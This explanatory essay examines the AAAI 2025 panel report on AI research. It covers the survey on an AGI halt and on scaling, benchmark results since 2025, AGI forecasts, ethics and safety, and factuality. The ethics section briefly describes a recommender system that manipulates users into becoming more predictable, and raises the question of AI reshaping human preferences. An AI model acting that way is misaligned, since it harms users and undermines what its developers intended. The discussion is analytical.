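People who favour a halt can point out that up to 30% of those who answered were willing to stop a line of research in their own field indefinitely, until it met a very strict condition. Some of the 30% may have been undecided, but the figure would still be striking. They can also argue that the 82% support for public control undermines the 70% opposition to a halt. If researchers do not know how to control AGI, a government that took it over from a company could give it instructions but, like the company, could not ensure that it followed them. On this view, researchers have to know how to control AGI before they continue developing it, so the majority was wrong to oppose a halt.

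Opponents of a halt reply that researchers learn to control AI systems by building and studying them. The ethics chapter of AAAI's report gives the example that developers can now guide a model's behaviour with instructions in plain English, such as telling it to prefer the answer that a wise and peaceful person might give. The chapter's chairs write that most AI researchers would have laughed at this idea five years earlier. The technique depends on a model that understands English well, so a halt before such models existed would have prevented its discovery.

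The chairs, Conitzer and Russell, add that today's methods of this kind tend to be "extremely brittle", and that it is uncertain whether any is the right way to proceed. Supporters of a halt can therefore use the same example, because capable models made a new safety method possible but spread around the world before the method was reliable.

The disagreement is largely about timing. If most of the work on control requires systems close to AGI, an early halt would delay both the danger and the solution. But if researchers could do most of that work with existing models, a halt would hold it back much less and give them time to catch up. A survey could include questions about which of these views researchers hold and what evidence of control they would need before letting AGI research resume.

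## Why did most respondents doubt that scaling would yield AGI, and has the doubt held up?

AAAI has not published respondents' reasons for doubting that scaling would produce AGI, but the panel's chapters contain several likely ones. LLMs' reasoning is not guaranteed to be sound, they have no bodies with which to learn about the physical world, and in early 2025 they were poor at long plans. AI systems have since improved a great deal on tests of reasoning, mathematics and long tasks. This progress weakens the doubt but does not refute it, partly because much of the improvement seems to have come from methods other than making models larger.

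### The question

Nobody outside AAAI can quote the full question without the questionnaire. The panel's summary quotes the phrase "scaling up current AI approaches" and reports that 76% of those who answered thought this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed in yielding AGI. The figure combines the two answers, so it doesn't distinguish someone who put the odds at one in three from someone who thought success nearly impossible.

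"Current AI approaches" is a vague term. AAAI's respondents could have been thinking of LLMs alone or of every established AI technique. AI Impacts had the same difficulty with "current methods" in *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019). It took the term to mean already known techniques, with no "qualitatively new ideas", and admitted that this definition was imprecise.

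### Four claims that people have drawn from it

Commentators have used the 76% figure to support at least four claims: that larger models alone will not be enough for AGI, that today's methods as a whole will not be enough, that AGI is far off, and that companies are wasting the money they spend on scaling.

The survey answer best supports the claim that larger models would not produce AGI. Researchers who doubt that scaling up all current approaches would produce AGI should also doubt that scaling up LLMs would, because LLMs are only one of those approaches. Live Science and the headline in The Decoder described the question as one about LLMs. This was inaccurate but fairly harmless, since the share who doubted scaling LLMs should be at least as high as the share who doubted scaling all current approaches.

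The result is weaker evidence about today's methods as a whole. Scaling adds resources to a method without changing it, but researchers can also improve a method or combine it with others. Someone who answered "very unlikely" might still expect AGI from a neural network with a better memory, trained much as today's are. The panel went a little beyond the question when it wrote that the answers suggested doubts about whether current machine learning paradigms were sufficient. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, which first appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, went much further, reporting that AAAI had asked whether neural networks alone would be enough and that the vast majority had said no.

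The question did not include a date either, so the 76% figure doesn't show how soon respondents expected AGI. One researcher could expect somebody to invent a better method within three years, while another could think scaling will work but take until 2060. Slashdot, a technology news site, summarised a newspaper article that cited the survey and asked how anyone could be sure that AGI was "just around the corner". The survey doesn't help to answer that question, though it is a fair one to put to the companies.

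A low chance of success can justify a large investment if the payoff is big enough. Suppose a company gives scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI, which a respondent could well call "unlikely", and thinks AGI would earn it $1 trillion. The expected return is $200 billion, so spending $100 billion would be a reasonable bet. Companies can also profit from systems that fall short of AGI. Panel member Dietterich told Live Science that large technological advances had taken 10 to 20 years to show big returns, and that he expected many of the new AI companies to fail and a few to be wildly successful.

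### "Dead end"

Headline writers tended to choose the strongest of these claims. Live Science called current models a "dead end" and reported that most of the researchers thought money would not get the companies out of it. Landymore's article for the technology site Futurism, *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End*, added the claim about waste. TechFinitive chose a more careful headline, *Today's large language models may never be good enough for Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, but its article reported that researchers thought the companies were wrong to hope for AGI from LLMs.

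The published answer does not show whether most respondents saw scaling as a dead end that companies would have to abandon, or as necessary but insufficient. On the second view, the companies were right to scale but would need something else as well.

Gizmodo reported that scaling "will not be sufficient", omitting that respondents had answered in terms of probability. ELLIS Alicante kept the answer options and the reference to current approaches. RTInsights put "Cautious Optimism for AGI" in its headline because it also considered the answers on policy.

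The AFP report *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* (Barfield, 2025) presented the result as part of a dispute between academics and companies. In early 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that systems pointing towards AGI were coming into view, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said AGI could arrive as early as 2026. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt, an AAAI fellow, suspected a commercial motive, because companies needed their investments to pay off. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge suggested instead that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join a company that is scaling them up. The two groups would then disagree even if everyone was sincere.

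This also affects how much weight to give the academics' opinion. If optimists leave universities for AI companies, a sample that is two-thirds academic will have a larger share of doubters than the field as a whole, regardless of who is right.

### Reasoning without guarantees

The most developed technical argument in AAAI's report is that LLMs produce plausible reasoning with no guarantee that it is correct. Scaling can make a model right 99% of the time instead of 90%, but the user still can't tell which answers are wrong. By contrast, engineers can use a solver to prove that a chip design never enters a faulty state on any possible input.

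The reasoning chapter's chairs want researchers to restore such guarantees by building them into the method or checking the output afterwards. They list it as an open question whether AGI-level reasoning will need breakthroughs beyond both LLMs and traditional symbolic methods.

A lack of guarantees is a good reason not to let an LLM run a power station unsupervised, but a much weaker reason to think that LLMs will never reach human level, because people rarely reason with guarantees either. The chairs themselves write that such reasoning is hard for humans, and that successful formal methods show "decidedly superhuman" abilities. An AI system could therefore match a good human lawyer or engineer and still fail the chairs' test.

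### How much symbolic AI would be needed?

Respondents to the reasoning theme also estimated the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques that an AI system would need for human-level reasoning. At least 50% was the choice of 61.8% of them, including 24.8% who chose 75% or more. The other 38.2% chose 25% or less. The chapter's figures imply that about 262 people answered, so the majority would be about 162 people, or roughly a third of everyone who took the survey. The Decoder described this majority as over 60% of researchers.

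The meaning of "50% symbolic" is unclear, because respondents may have been thinking of code, computing time, or the share of difficult steps that a symbolic program handles. A system that uses a neural network to suggest a proof and a small program to check it might be 1% symbolic by computing time, although the check is what makes the proof trustworthy.

Some of the systems in Scientific American's article show why people find it attractive to combine neural networks with symbolic programs. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher who trained at MIT, worked on programs that answer questions about a scene, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A neural network on its own needed 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy. Mao used a neural network to recognise the objects and a symbolic program to work out how they were related, and needed a tenth as many examples. With only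 7,000, her system was right 92% of the time. The combined system needs far less data, but the neural network could also do the task on its own, so a company with plenty of data could reach the same accuracy by scaling.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), thinks the history of AI is evidence against the majority view. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that simpler methods with more computing power had repeatedly beaten programs with human knowledge built in. He told *Nature* that the lesson still applied and that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element was "probably a mistake".

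His critics reply that the winning systems often contain symbolic parts. Stockfish, the best chess program, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. But a poor combination of neural and symbolic AI can be useless. Marcus and Doug Lenat, who spent decades building Cyc, a database of common-sense rules, had GPT-3 translate a sentence into Cyc's logical language. The output looked right at first but contained serious errors, including the conclusion that a date was touching a blue object.

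LLMs have become much better at writing in formal languages since GPT-3 came out in 2020. Mathematicians now use a formal language called Lean, which lets a computer check every step of a proof. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, refers to hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated with AI, many with proofs in Lean. The LLM generates the ideas, and a symbolic program checks the proofs. Those who called for symbolic methods can claim this as a success. So can those who expected LLMs to keep improving, because the checker is an old kind of program and the advance came from better models.

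### The argument from bodies

In the embodied AI chapter, Mackworth argues that intelligence develops through a physical body's interaction with a real environment. Writers leave out what every reader already knows, so text contains little of the everyday knowledge that a robot needs. Few people write down, for instance, that a full cup must stay upright when carried. On this view, adding more text would not supply that knowledge.

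Three-quarters of respondents on the embodied AI theme agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research. A respondent could agree with this and still think AGI was possible without embodiment. Mackworth himself lists as an open question whether developers could use existing language models to improve robots.

According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a success rate of 96%. This is progress on a real job, but a robot with that success rate would still get 40 parts wrong in every 1,000, and a production line is far more predictable than a kitchen. The objection based on embodiment has probably weakened less than the other technical objections, though it matters less to anyone who defines AGI by office work.

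### Brooks on hype

The chapter that Rodney Brooks chaired is more about expectations than methods. He used the hype cycle, a chart from the research firm Gartner that tracks public excitement about a technology through five stages. Excitement rises to a peak of inflated expectations, falls as people become disappointed, and recovers to a "plateau of productivity". Gartner estimated in November 2024 that generative AI had just passed its peak. Brooks told Gizmodo that this pattern had occurred in so many fields that people should be cautious about claims of what was coming "any second now".

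Of those who answered this theme, 79% thought that public perceptions of AI's capabilities did not match reality. Live Science linked this figure to evidence that progress had stalled, but the figure does not show whether respondents thought the public overestimated or underestimated AI. Most respondents probably meant that the public overestimated it, since 74% also thought hype was driving the direction of research.

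Kautz, who chaired the chapter on factuality, told Gizmodo that most of the public, and most scientists, underestimated the best systems. He thought perceptions lagged a year or two behind the technology. He and Brooks could both be right if people expect too much of future AI but underestimate current systems.

The hype cycle tracks expectations, which can fall while a technology improves. Gartner's estimate would have been a poor guide to what happened next in mathematics and programming.

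### Had scaling reached a plateau?

Stuart Russell, who co-chaired the ethics chapter, made the strongest claim about scaling in a New Scientist interview that TechFinitive and Landymore both quote. He said that about a year earlier, which would be early 2024, it had begun to be obvious that "the benefits of scaling in the conventional sense had plateaued". He also thought the investments were misplaced, because the companies had made no comparable effort to understand how their models worked. Russell's opinion is close to the claim that the money was wasted, but the survey answer doesn't show that the 76% shared it.

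Some evidence at the time pointed to a plateau. Landymore cites reports from November 2024 that OpenAI's next GPT model was improving much less than earlier versions had, and in some respects not at all. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said in December that the easy gains were over, though he saw no reason the industry could not keep scaling up.

Russell also gave Live Science a more theoretical reason. Current approaches, he said, all train large feedforward circuits, which pass information through a fixed series of layers with no loops. To check whether a chain of stones on a Go board is connected, an ordinary program can step from each stone to the next, however long the chain is, but a feedforward circuit has a fixed number of steps, so it must approximate the rule by storing many particular patterns. Russell compares the result to a lookup table with gaps, and thinks this explains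 why ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs.

Reasoning models partly avoid the problem. An LLM runs its circuit once for each piece of text it produces, and each run can use what earlier runs wrote, so a long chain of reasoning works somewhat like a loop. Russell's objection is strongest for models that answer immediately, which is probably one reason he specified scaling "in the conventional sense".

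Altman's logarithmic formula helps explain how people could look at the same progress and disagree about whether it had stopped. The curve looks almost flat when plotted against money, but resources were growing quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3, which multiply to about 11. Because resources grew roughly tenfold each year, a logarithmic curve would rise by the same amount each year for as long as that growth lasted.

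If spending stopped growing and the other two trends continued, resources would grow 4.5 times a year and each step would take about a year and a half. Progress would slow noticeably but not stop. All this assumes Altman's formula is right. Genewein and colleagues think nobody can yet say whether capabilities will keep growing steadily, speed up, or do something in between.

Some of the evidence for a plateau did not last. Live Science reported that some respondents blamed these bottlenecks for the absence of OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. TechSpot wrote in March 2025 that the performance of the best models had plateaued, but it kept improving over the following 18 months.

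### Tests since March 2025

ARC Prize, a nonprofit, designs puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. According to its *Leaderboard*, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tested "passive fluid intelligence", the ability to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games that the AI has to figure out as it plays. These games test abilities close to several that the panel thought AI lacked.

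When ARC Prize launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, its paper of the same name reported that the best model scored 0.5%, while humans could solve every game. Less than six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000. The same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that presents the games to the model and carries information from one move to the next. The standard harness keeps the notes a model chooses to save, while the other uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score for comparisons with other companies' models.

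OpenAI had already found that the harness mattered. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company said it was surprised by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When it let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress old material to save space, the score tripled. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI has an interest in showing that the test undervalued its product, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also show a large difference between harnesses.

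The panel had listed the lack of a structured memory for events as a fundamental weakness. These results suggest that this lack did hold the models back, and that developers could considerably reduce the problem with fairly ordinary software.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI, shows an even larger change. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch corrected the set in between, leaving 43 of the original 50 problems, but faulty problems could not account for most of a rise that large. Epoch has since said the set is too easy to distinguish between the best models.

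METR measures planning and persistence more directly. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 as the panel was finishing. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

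A longer horizon implies fewer uncorrected errors. If a system gets each step wrong with probability *e* and never corrects itself, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/*e* steps. To have the same chance on a task 16 times as long, it would need an error rate about 16 times lower or the ability to correct its mistakes. Either would be progress on the panel's complaint about long-term planning. However, most of METR's tasks involve software, and a 50% success rate would be too low for most jobs.

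| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) | The harness makes a large difference |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | Epoch corrected the problems in between |
| METR's time horizon | About 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) | METR has too few long tasks |

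Newer models have appeared since Astra. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

Users may notice less of a difference. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a summary of late-November rankings from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists scores from Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, only 24 more than Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 24-point lead means winning about 53% of direct comparisons. Yet Opus 4.6 had scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Someone who uses AI mainly for everyday questions could believe that progress had stalled, because older models already answered those questions well.

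### Where the gains came from

A test score measures a whole system, so it doesn't show how much each part contributed. Developers have improved their systems in at least four ways since 2024. They have trained larger models on more data. They have used reinforcement learning on reasoning, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. They have also let models use more computing power before answering, and given them better harnesses and tools, such as the ability to run programs.

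The clearest evidence concerns harnesses, because ARC Prize tested the same model, Astra, with two of them. Model size therefore cannot explain the 37-point gap between its scores. Both results also depended on the model's ability to make good use of its notes, and the comparison does not show how OpenAI produced that ability.

Genewein and colleagues' growth rates offer a rough way to separate scaling from better methods. Their three factors multiply, so it is fair to compare them by their logarithms. On that basis, algorithms account for about 45% of the yearly growth in effective computing power, and hardware and spending for about 55%. They also cite a higher estimate for algorithms, sixfold growth a year, which would raise the algorithmic share to about 58%. By either estimate, companies that had only bought more chips would have progressed much more slowly. But the algorithmic gains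 mostly came from many small changes, which few respondents would have called a new approach.

Reinforcement learning has also eased the shortage of data. Live Science reported projections that developers would run out of human-written text by about 2030, and that training on AI-generated text could make models collapse under their own errors. Genewein and colleagues think models may get past this limit relatively smoothly by learning from their own attempts at tasks, in simulations and in the real world. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the model's answers, so its mistakes need not contaminate its training. The method is harder to apply to work without a clear right answer, such as writing a good novel or running a school.

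These gains may not continue. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told New Scientist that extra computing power at answer time was "unlikely to be a silver bullet". The philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already have would take about five times the world's annual electricity generation. More efficient algorithms would reduce the electricity needed, but nobody knows by how much. Genewein and colleagues think it equally possible that the current paradigm will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

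### Does this count as scaling up a current approach?

If respondents took the phrase to mean training larger LLMs on more text, the companies' behaviour supports the 76% who doubted it would yield AGI. OpenAI and its competitors also added reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools, presumably because size alone improved the models too little to justify the cost.

The doubt looks much weaker on a broader reading of what counts as a current method. Reinforcement learning on reasoning, extra computing power at answer time and tool use all existed when AAAI published its report, and several chapters mention them. They were current methods by AI Impacts' definition, because extending them required no qualitatively new idea. Much of the progress since then has come from doing more of each.

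Respondents who took the survey in autumn 2024 may never have used a reasoning model, while those who took it a few months later probably had, so two people could have given the same answer and meant different things by it.

Some of the panel's objections still stand. A harness that stores notes does not change the model's weights, so the system in these tests does not learn continuously in the way the panel meant. High scores in mathematics and puzzle games are also poor evidence of how well a model understands the physical world. But anyone who doubted scaling mainly because LLMs could not reason through unfamiliar problems or keep to a long plan now has good reason to be less confident in that doubt.

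### The remaining sceptics

Yann LeCun, a founder of deep learning, told AFP in February 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was spending heavily on LLMs, so his view is hard to attribute to self-interest. He still held it in September 2026, when he called LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026).

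Gary Marcus agrees with LeCun about LLMs but disagrees about what should replace them. Marcus favours combining neural networks with symbolic AI, and believes recent developments are settling the argument in his favour. LeCun has called such combinations "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. The 76% of respondents who doubted scaling probably include people from both camps, who agree much more about the problem than about the solution. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2025), a paper from AAAI's own conference, argues that deep neural networks in general are poor candidates for AGI and that the real threat comes from the limitations and misuse of existing systems.

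Marcus also disputed claims that Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). His case is reasonable, since ARC Prize itself did not claim that Astra was AGI, and solving puzzle games is a small part of what most people mean by the term. EconoTimes (2026), in an article on Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, points out that OpenAI, which defines AGI by economically valuable work, did not report a result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of such work.

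Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes a comment in *Nature* in which four UC San Diego academics argue that human-level AI has already arrived. Researchers at their university had found that people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time in a Turing test, where a judge tries to tell a person from a machine through conversation. If the four are right, the respondents were wrong almost as soon as they answered. But they and Marcus disagree mostly about how to define AGI, which another test score is unlikely to settle.

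### Forecasts

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. Among the prominent forecasts, the one with the latest arrival date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a median estimate of an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

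Together these figures imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050, since half of the 80% falls before that date. They depend on a demanding definition that requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that outperformed nearly all mathematicians and programmers but only the average therapist would not qualify.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus, which uses different definitions, expected AGI much sooner. In July 2026 their median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

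The institute's panel may be too cautious. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute noted that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But experts can underestimate progress on tests and still be right about AGI, because the tests cover the parts of a job that are easiest to score. The date an expert forecasts for AGI is also not evidence of whether current methods will produce it. To connect the forecasts with the 76%, a survey would need to ask the same people when they expect AGI and which methods they expect to produce it.

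## What does the report say about the ethics, safety and reliability of AI in use?

AI systems can do harm long before anyone would call them AGI, and four chapters of AAAI's report are largely about systems that people already use. Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who chaired the chapter on ethics and safety, argue that researchers should stop dividing work on present and future harms between two separate communities. The more practical chapters on factuality, evaluation and agents describe systems that state falsehoods, tests that miss much of what matters in real use, and agents whose decisions are hard to explain. Models have become much better at recalling facts since the report came out, but they still make things up.

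### Two distinctions that people confuse

Conitzer and Russell argue that whether a problem concerns ethics or safety is separate from whether it arises now or later. They call misleading the usual view that "AI ethics" researchers study immediate harms such as unfair discrimination, while "AI safety" researchers study future ones such as human extinction. A self-driving car that runs over pedestrians is a safety problem today. Extinction is also an ethical matter, because building an AI system with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be morally wrong.

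Some problems involve both ethics and safety. Risk-assessment algorithms, which estimate things like how likely a person is to commit a crime, can discriminate unfairly. When police rely on these predictions, the discrimination can also put people in unsafe situations. Conitzer and Russell also give the example of a recommender system that gradually manipulates its users into believing conspiracy theories.

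The report's best example is probably the recommender system, because the same technical fault could cause trouble now and later. Suppose a developer trains a system to get as many clicks as possible. The system can raise its score by finding videos that a user likes, but also by turning the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. The objective rewards this manipulation even though the developer never wanted it. Those who study today's video feeds and those who worry about far more capable systems both need better ways to specify what a system should do.

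Conitzer and Russell think one requirement unites all these concerns: AI systems should behave in ways that benefit humans. They admit that philosophers disagree about what "beneficial" means. The principle therefore won't settle many actual disputes, such as how much privacy to give up for better medical research.

Conitzer and Russell's argument is also stronger on how ethics and safety overlap than on how to prioritize them. Two researchers can agree about the overlap and still compete for the same grant or the same hour of a legislator's time. Conitzer and Russell write that immediate harms deserve attention, but they don't propose a way to divide money between those harms and future ones. This matters because 57.86% of those who answered the ethics questions were concerned about a lack of resources for AI ethics research.

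### How the communities came apart

The history of AI partly explains this. The field went through several "winters", when its reputation suffered because researchers had promised too much. Many people in machine learning avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" and stressed that their work was rigorous statistics. AI researchers learned not to speculate about the future, and outsiders such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom did it instead. A community formed around the long-term questions, including whether people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves.

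Another community studied harms that were already happening. It found somewhat more support among academic AI researchers and set up its own conferences, including AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Some of its members disliked talk of the distant future for a different reason, suspecting companies of playing up extreme outcomes to make their products seem important and to distract people from the damage those companies were already doing.

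Conitzer and Russell doubt that a company gains much from saying its technology will end humanity, although they accept that a sense of inevitability could prevent an effective response. A company's motive is poor evidence about the risk, because it could exaggerate a real danger for selfish reasons.

The AI ethics and AI safety communities were never completely separate; both opposed lethal autonomous weapons, for example. AI's progress has also brought their subjects closer together. Romance scammers now use AI to change their faces during live video calls, and people use deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio) for disinformation and sexual abuse. Making a capable system do what people really want was once a problem for futurists, but developers now face it whenever they release a model.

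Conitzer had combined these concerns before in *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), which lists ten priorities for AI research, policy and practice and puts safety, reliability and equity together in one of them. Co-authors Eric Horvitz and Peter Stone also sat on the AAAI panel. Some panel members therefore already supported the chapter's call for unity, independently of the survey.

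### An association for both

Conitzer and Russell's main example of cooperation is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). It held its first conference in February 2025, a month before AAAI published the report, with 700 people attending in person and many more online. The attendance shows interest, but not how many people came from each community or whether they later worked together.

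The association's mission is to ensure that AI systems are "guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". "Guaranteed" is a very high standard. Engineers can sometimes meet it for safety with formal proofs, but for ethics they would first need agreement on what the system should do. A bank might want its lending program to approve men and women at the same rate and also to apply the same credit standard to everyone. If average credit records differ between the two groups, the program generally can't do both, and the bank can't use a proof to decide which to choose.

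### When to check a system, and who is responsible

Conitzer and Russell spend much of the chapter on questions they leave open. They ask whether developers should look for ethical and safety problems while designing a system, when it is ready for release, or continuously once people are using it. They also ask whether it is possible or hopeless to formally verify that a neural network meets ethical and safety requirements.

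Karen Myers, who chaired the evaluation chapter, notes that some AI systems adapt while running or keep learning after release, so their behaviour can change after they have passed a test. Testing these systems before release is therefore not enough. Monitoring them after release also has a weakness, because it may reveal a harm only after someone has suffered it.

It is also unclear who should be held responsible for a system that several companies built. An employer might screen job applicants with software that combines one firm's LLM, another firm's data and a third firm's ranking program. If the software rejects good candidates because of their accents, each supplier can blame the others. Conitzer and Russell ask whether designers could build such systems from modules that each have clear requirements. That would help when one module fails to meet its requirements, but less when every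 module meets them and the combined system still fails.

Universities normally require an ethics board to approve research on human subjects, but AI research has rarely gone through this process. Conitzer and Russell ask whether it should, for example when developers train a model on the whole web. They raise the same question about systems aimed at children, and cite a news report about a mother who sued a chatbot's maker, alleging that the chatbot had led her son to kill himself. University boards could review academic projects, but they have no authority over companies' products, which pose most of the risk to the public.

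Academics have an advantage as critics because they don't answer to shareholders, but they can't afford to build the leading models. Conitzer and Russell leave open whether universities need far more computing power, whether partnerships with companies would create too large a conflict of interest, and whether the problem will go away if scale becomes less important.

The hardest questions concern alignment. If a system should help bring about a future that humans prefer, its developers have to decide how to weigh the interests of everyone alive, and perhaps of people not yet born. They must also decide whether it should help users who want to harm others. Finally, they have to work out how to stop it from changing people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, a problem of which recommender systems are an early example.

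### What the survey respondents wanted

About a third of the survey's respondents chose the ethics and safety theme. Of these, 67.5% considered it relevant or very relevant to their research, as would be expected of people who chose it.

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Most pressing ethical challenges | Misinformation | 75% |
| | Privacy | 58.75% |
| | Responsibility | 49.38% |
| Key strategies for AI safety | Education | 74.38% |
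| | Technical research | 71.88% |
| | Regulation | 60.62% |
| Ways to foster collaboration | Joint conferences | 76.25% |
| | Multidisciplinary education | 64.38% |

The leading concerns are all about harms that exist today. The chapter does not list the other options or how many people picked them, so it is unclear whether respondents dismissed future dangers.

The percentages for the three strategies add up to well over 100%, so respondents could choose several, including both regulation and research. If the same people answered throughout, at least 32% must have chosen both. An even larger share, 85.5%, stressed multidisciplinary approaches.

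A smaller majority, 55.63%, wanted the ethics and safety communities to coordinate better. The summary of this result contrasts "short-term ethical concerns" with "long-term speculative research", a pairing that Conitzer and Russell reject a few pages earlier.

The written comments were less hopeful than the percentages. Some respondents asked for legal accountability and enforceable safety standards. Others thought AI ethics was too vague and too political to achieve much, or complained that nobody upheld the existing standards. One was frustrated that students graduated and did the opposite of what the world needed. Education was the most popular of the three strategies, but this comment is a reason for caution about it, since graduates also respond to what employers pay them to do.

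### Three ways to make a model more factual

Misinformation was the top concern in the ethics theme, and one source of it is AI systems that state falsehoods by mistake. Kautz, who chaired the chapter on factuality, calls it arguably the biggest area of AI research. He defines a system as factual if it does not output false statements. A system that never answers is therefore perfectly factual, a problem that comes up repeatedly in attempts to measure progress.

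Kautz describes three main techniques.

- **Fine-tuning**, or further training, can use documents about a subject or feedback from thousands of people who judge a model's answers. The feedback is expensive, so researchers are looking for ways to need less of it.
- **Retrieval-augmented generation** adds a search. The system finds documents relevant to a question, and the model composes an answer from them. The result is only as good as the documents, and a system that searches the whole web can repeat errors or treat satire as fact.
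- **Chain-of-thought** prompting breaks a question into smaller steps. It often includes a step in which the model looks back over its tentative conclusions for anything it has made up. The obvious weakness is that the model checking the answer is also the one that produced it.

Outside tools can provide a more independent check. A model can use a calculator for arithmetic or a citation index to find out whether an article exists. Developers can also write rules that answers must satisfy and have a separate program discard answers that break them. Amazon's cloud division already offered such a service when Kautz wrote. Such checks work well for subjects that can be reduced to rules, like an airline's refund policy, but not for most of what people ask a chatbot.

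For Kautz, a trustworthy system must be factual, understandable to people, robust to small changes and consistent with human values. Of the respondents, 70% thought it important for models to describe their own reasoning, and 61% favoured replacing neural networks with simpler models that people can understand. Only 24% saw much value in giving AI a human-like personality, and 59% thought trustworthiness was ill-defined.

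Around 60% of respondents disagreed that researchers would soon solve either problem. Kautz's chapter describes this as pessimism among "most scientists", a broader claim than the answers of a self-selected group can support.

### SimpleQA, then and now

As evidence that factuality was "far from solved", Kautz cites SimpleQA, a test he mistakenly credits to Google. His reference is to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, by Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), who all worked at OpenAI. The company announced the test in *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024). Google published a revised version in September 2025, six months after AAAI's report.

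SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short questions with a single answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Paid trainers wrote the questions, and a second trainer had to reach the same answer independently. The writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. Low scores were therefore partly due to how OpenAI built the test, and a model that failed half of it would fail a smaller share of ordinary questions.

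Kautz wrote that, as of December 2024, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half the questions correctly. The figures from Wei and colleagues support this claim and also show how much models differed in their responses when they lacked the answer.

| Model | Correct | Declined to answer | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | −5.4 |
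| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | −14.5 |

GPT-4o gave far more correct answers than Claude 3 Haiku but almost never declined to answer. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, as in the last column, Haiku scores higher, and a harsher penalty widens its lead. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong guess matters much more in a hospital than in a pub quiz.

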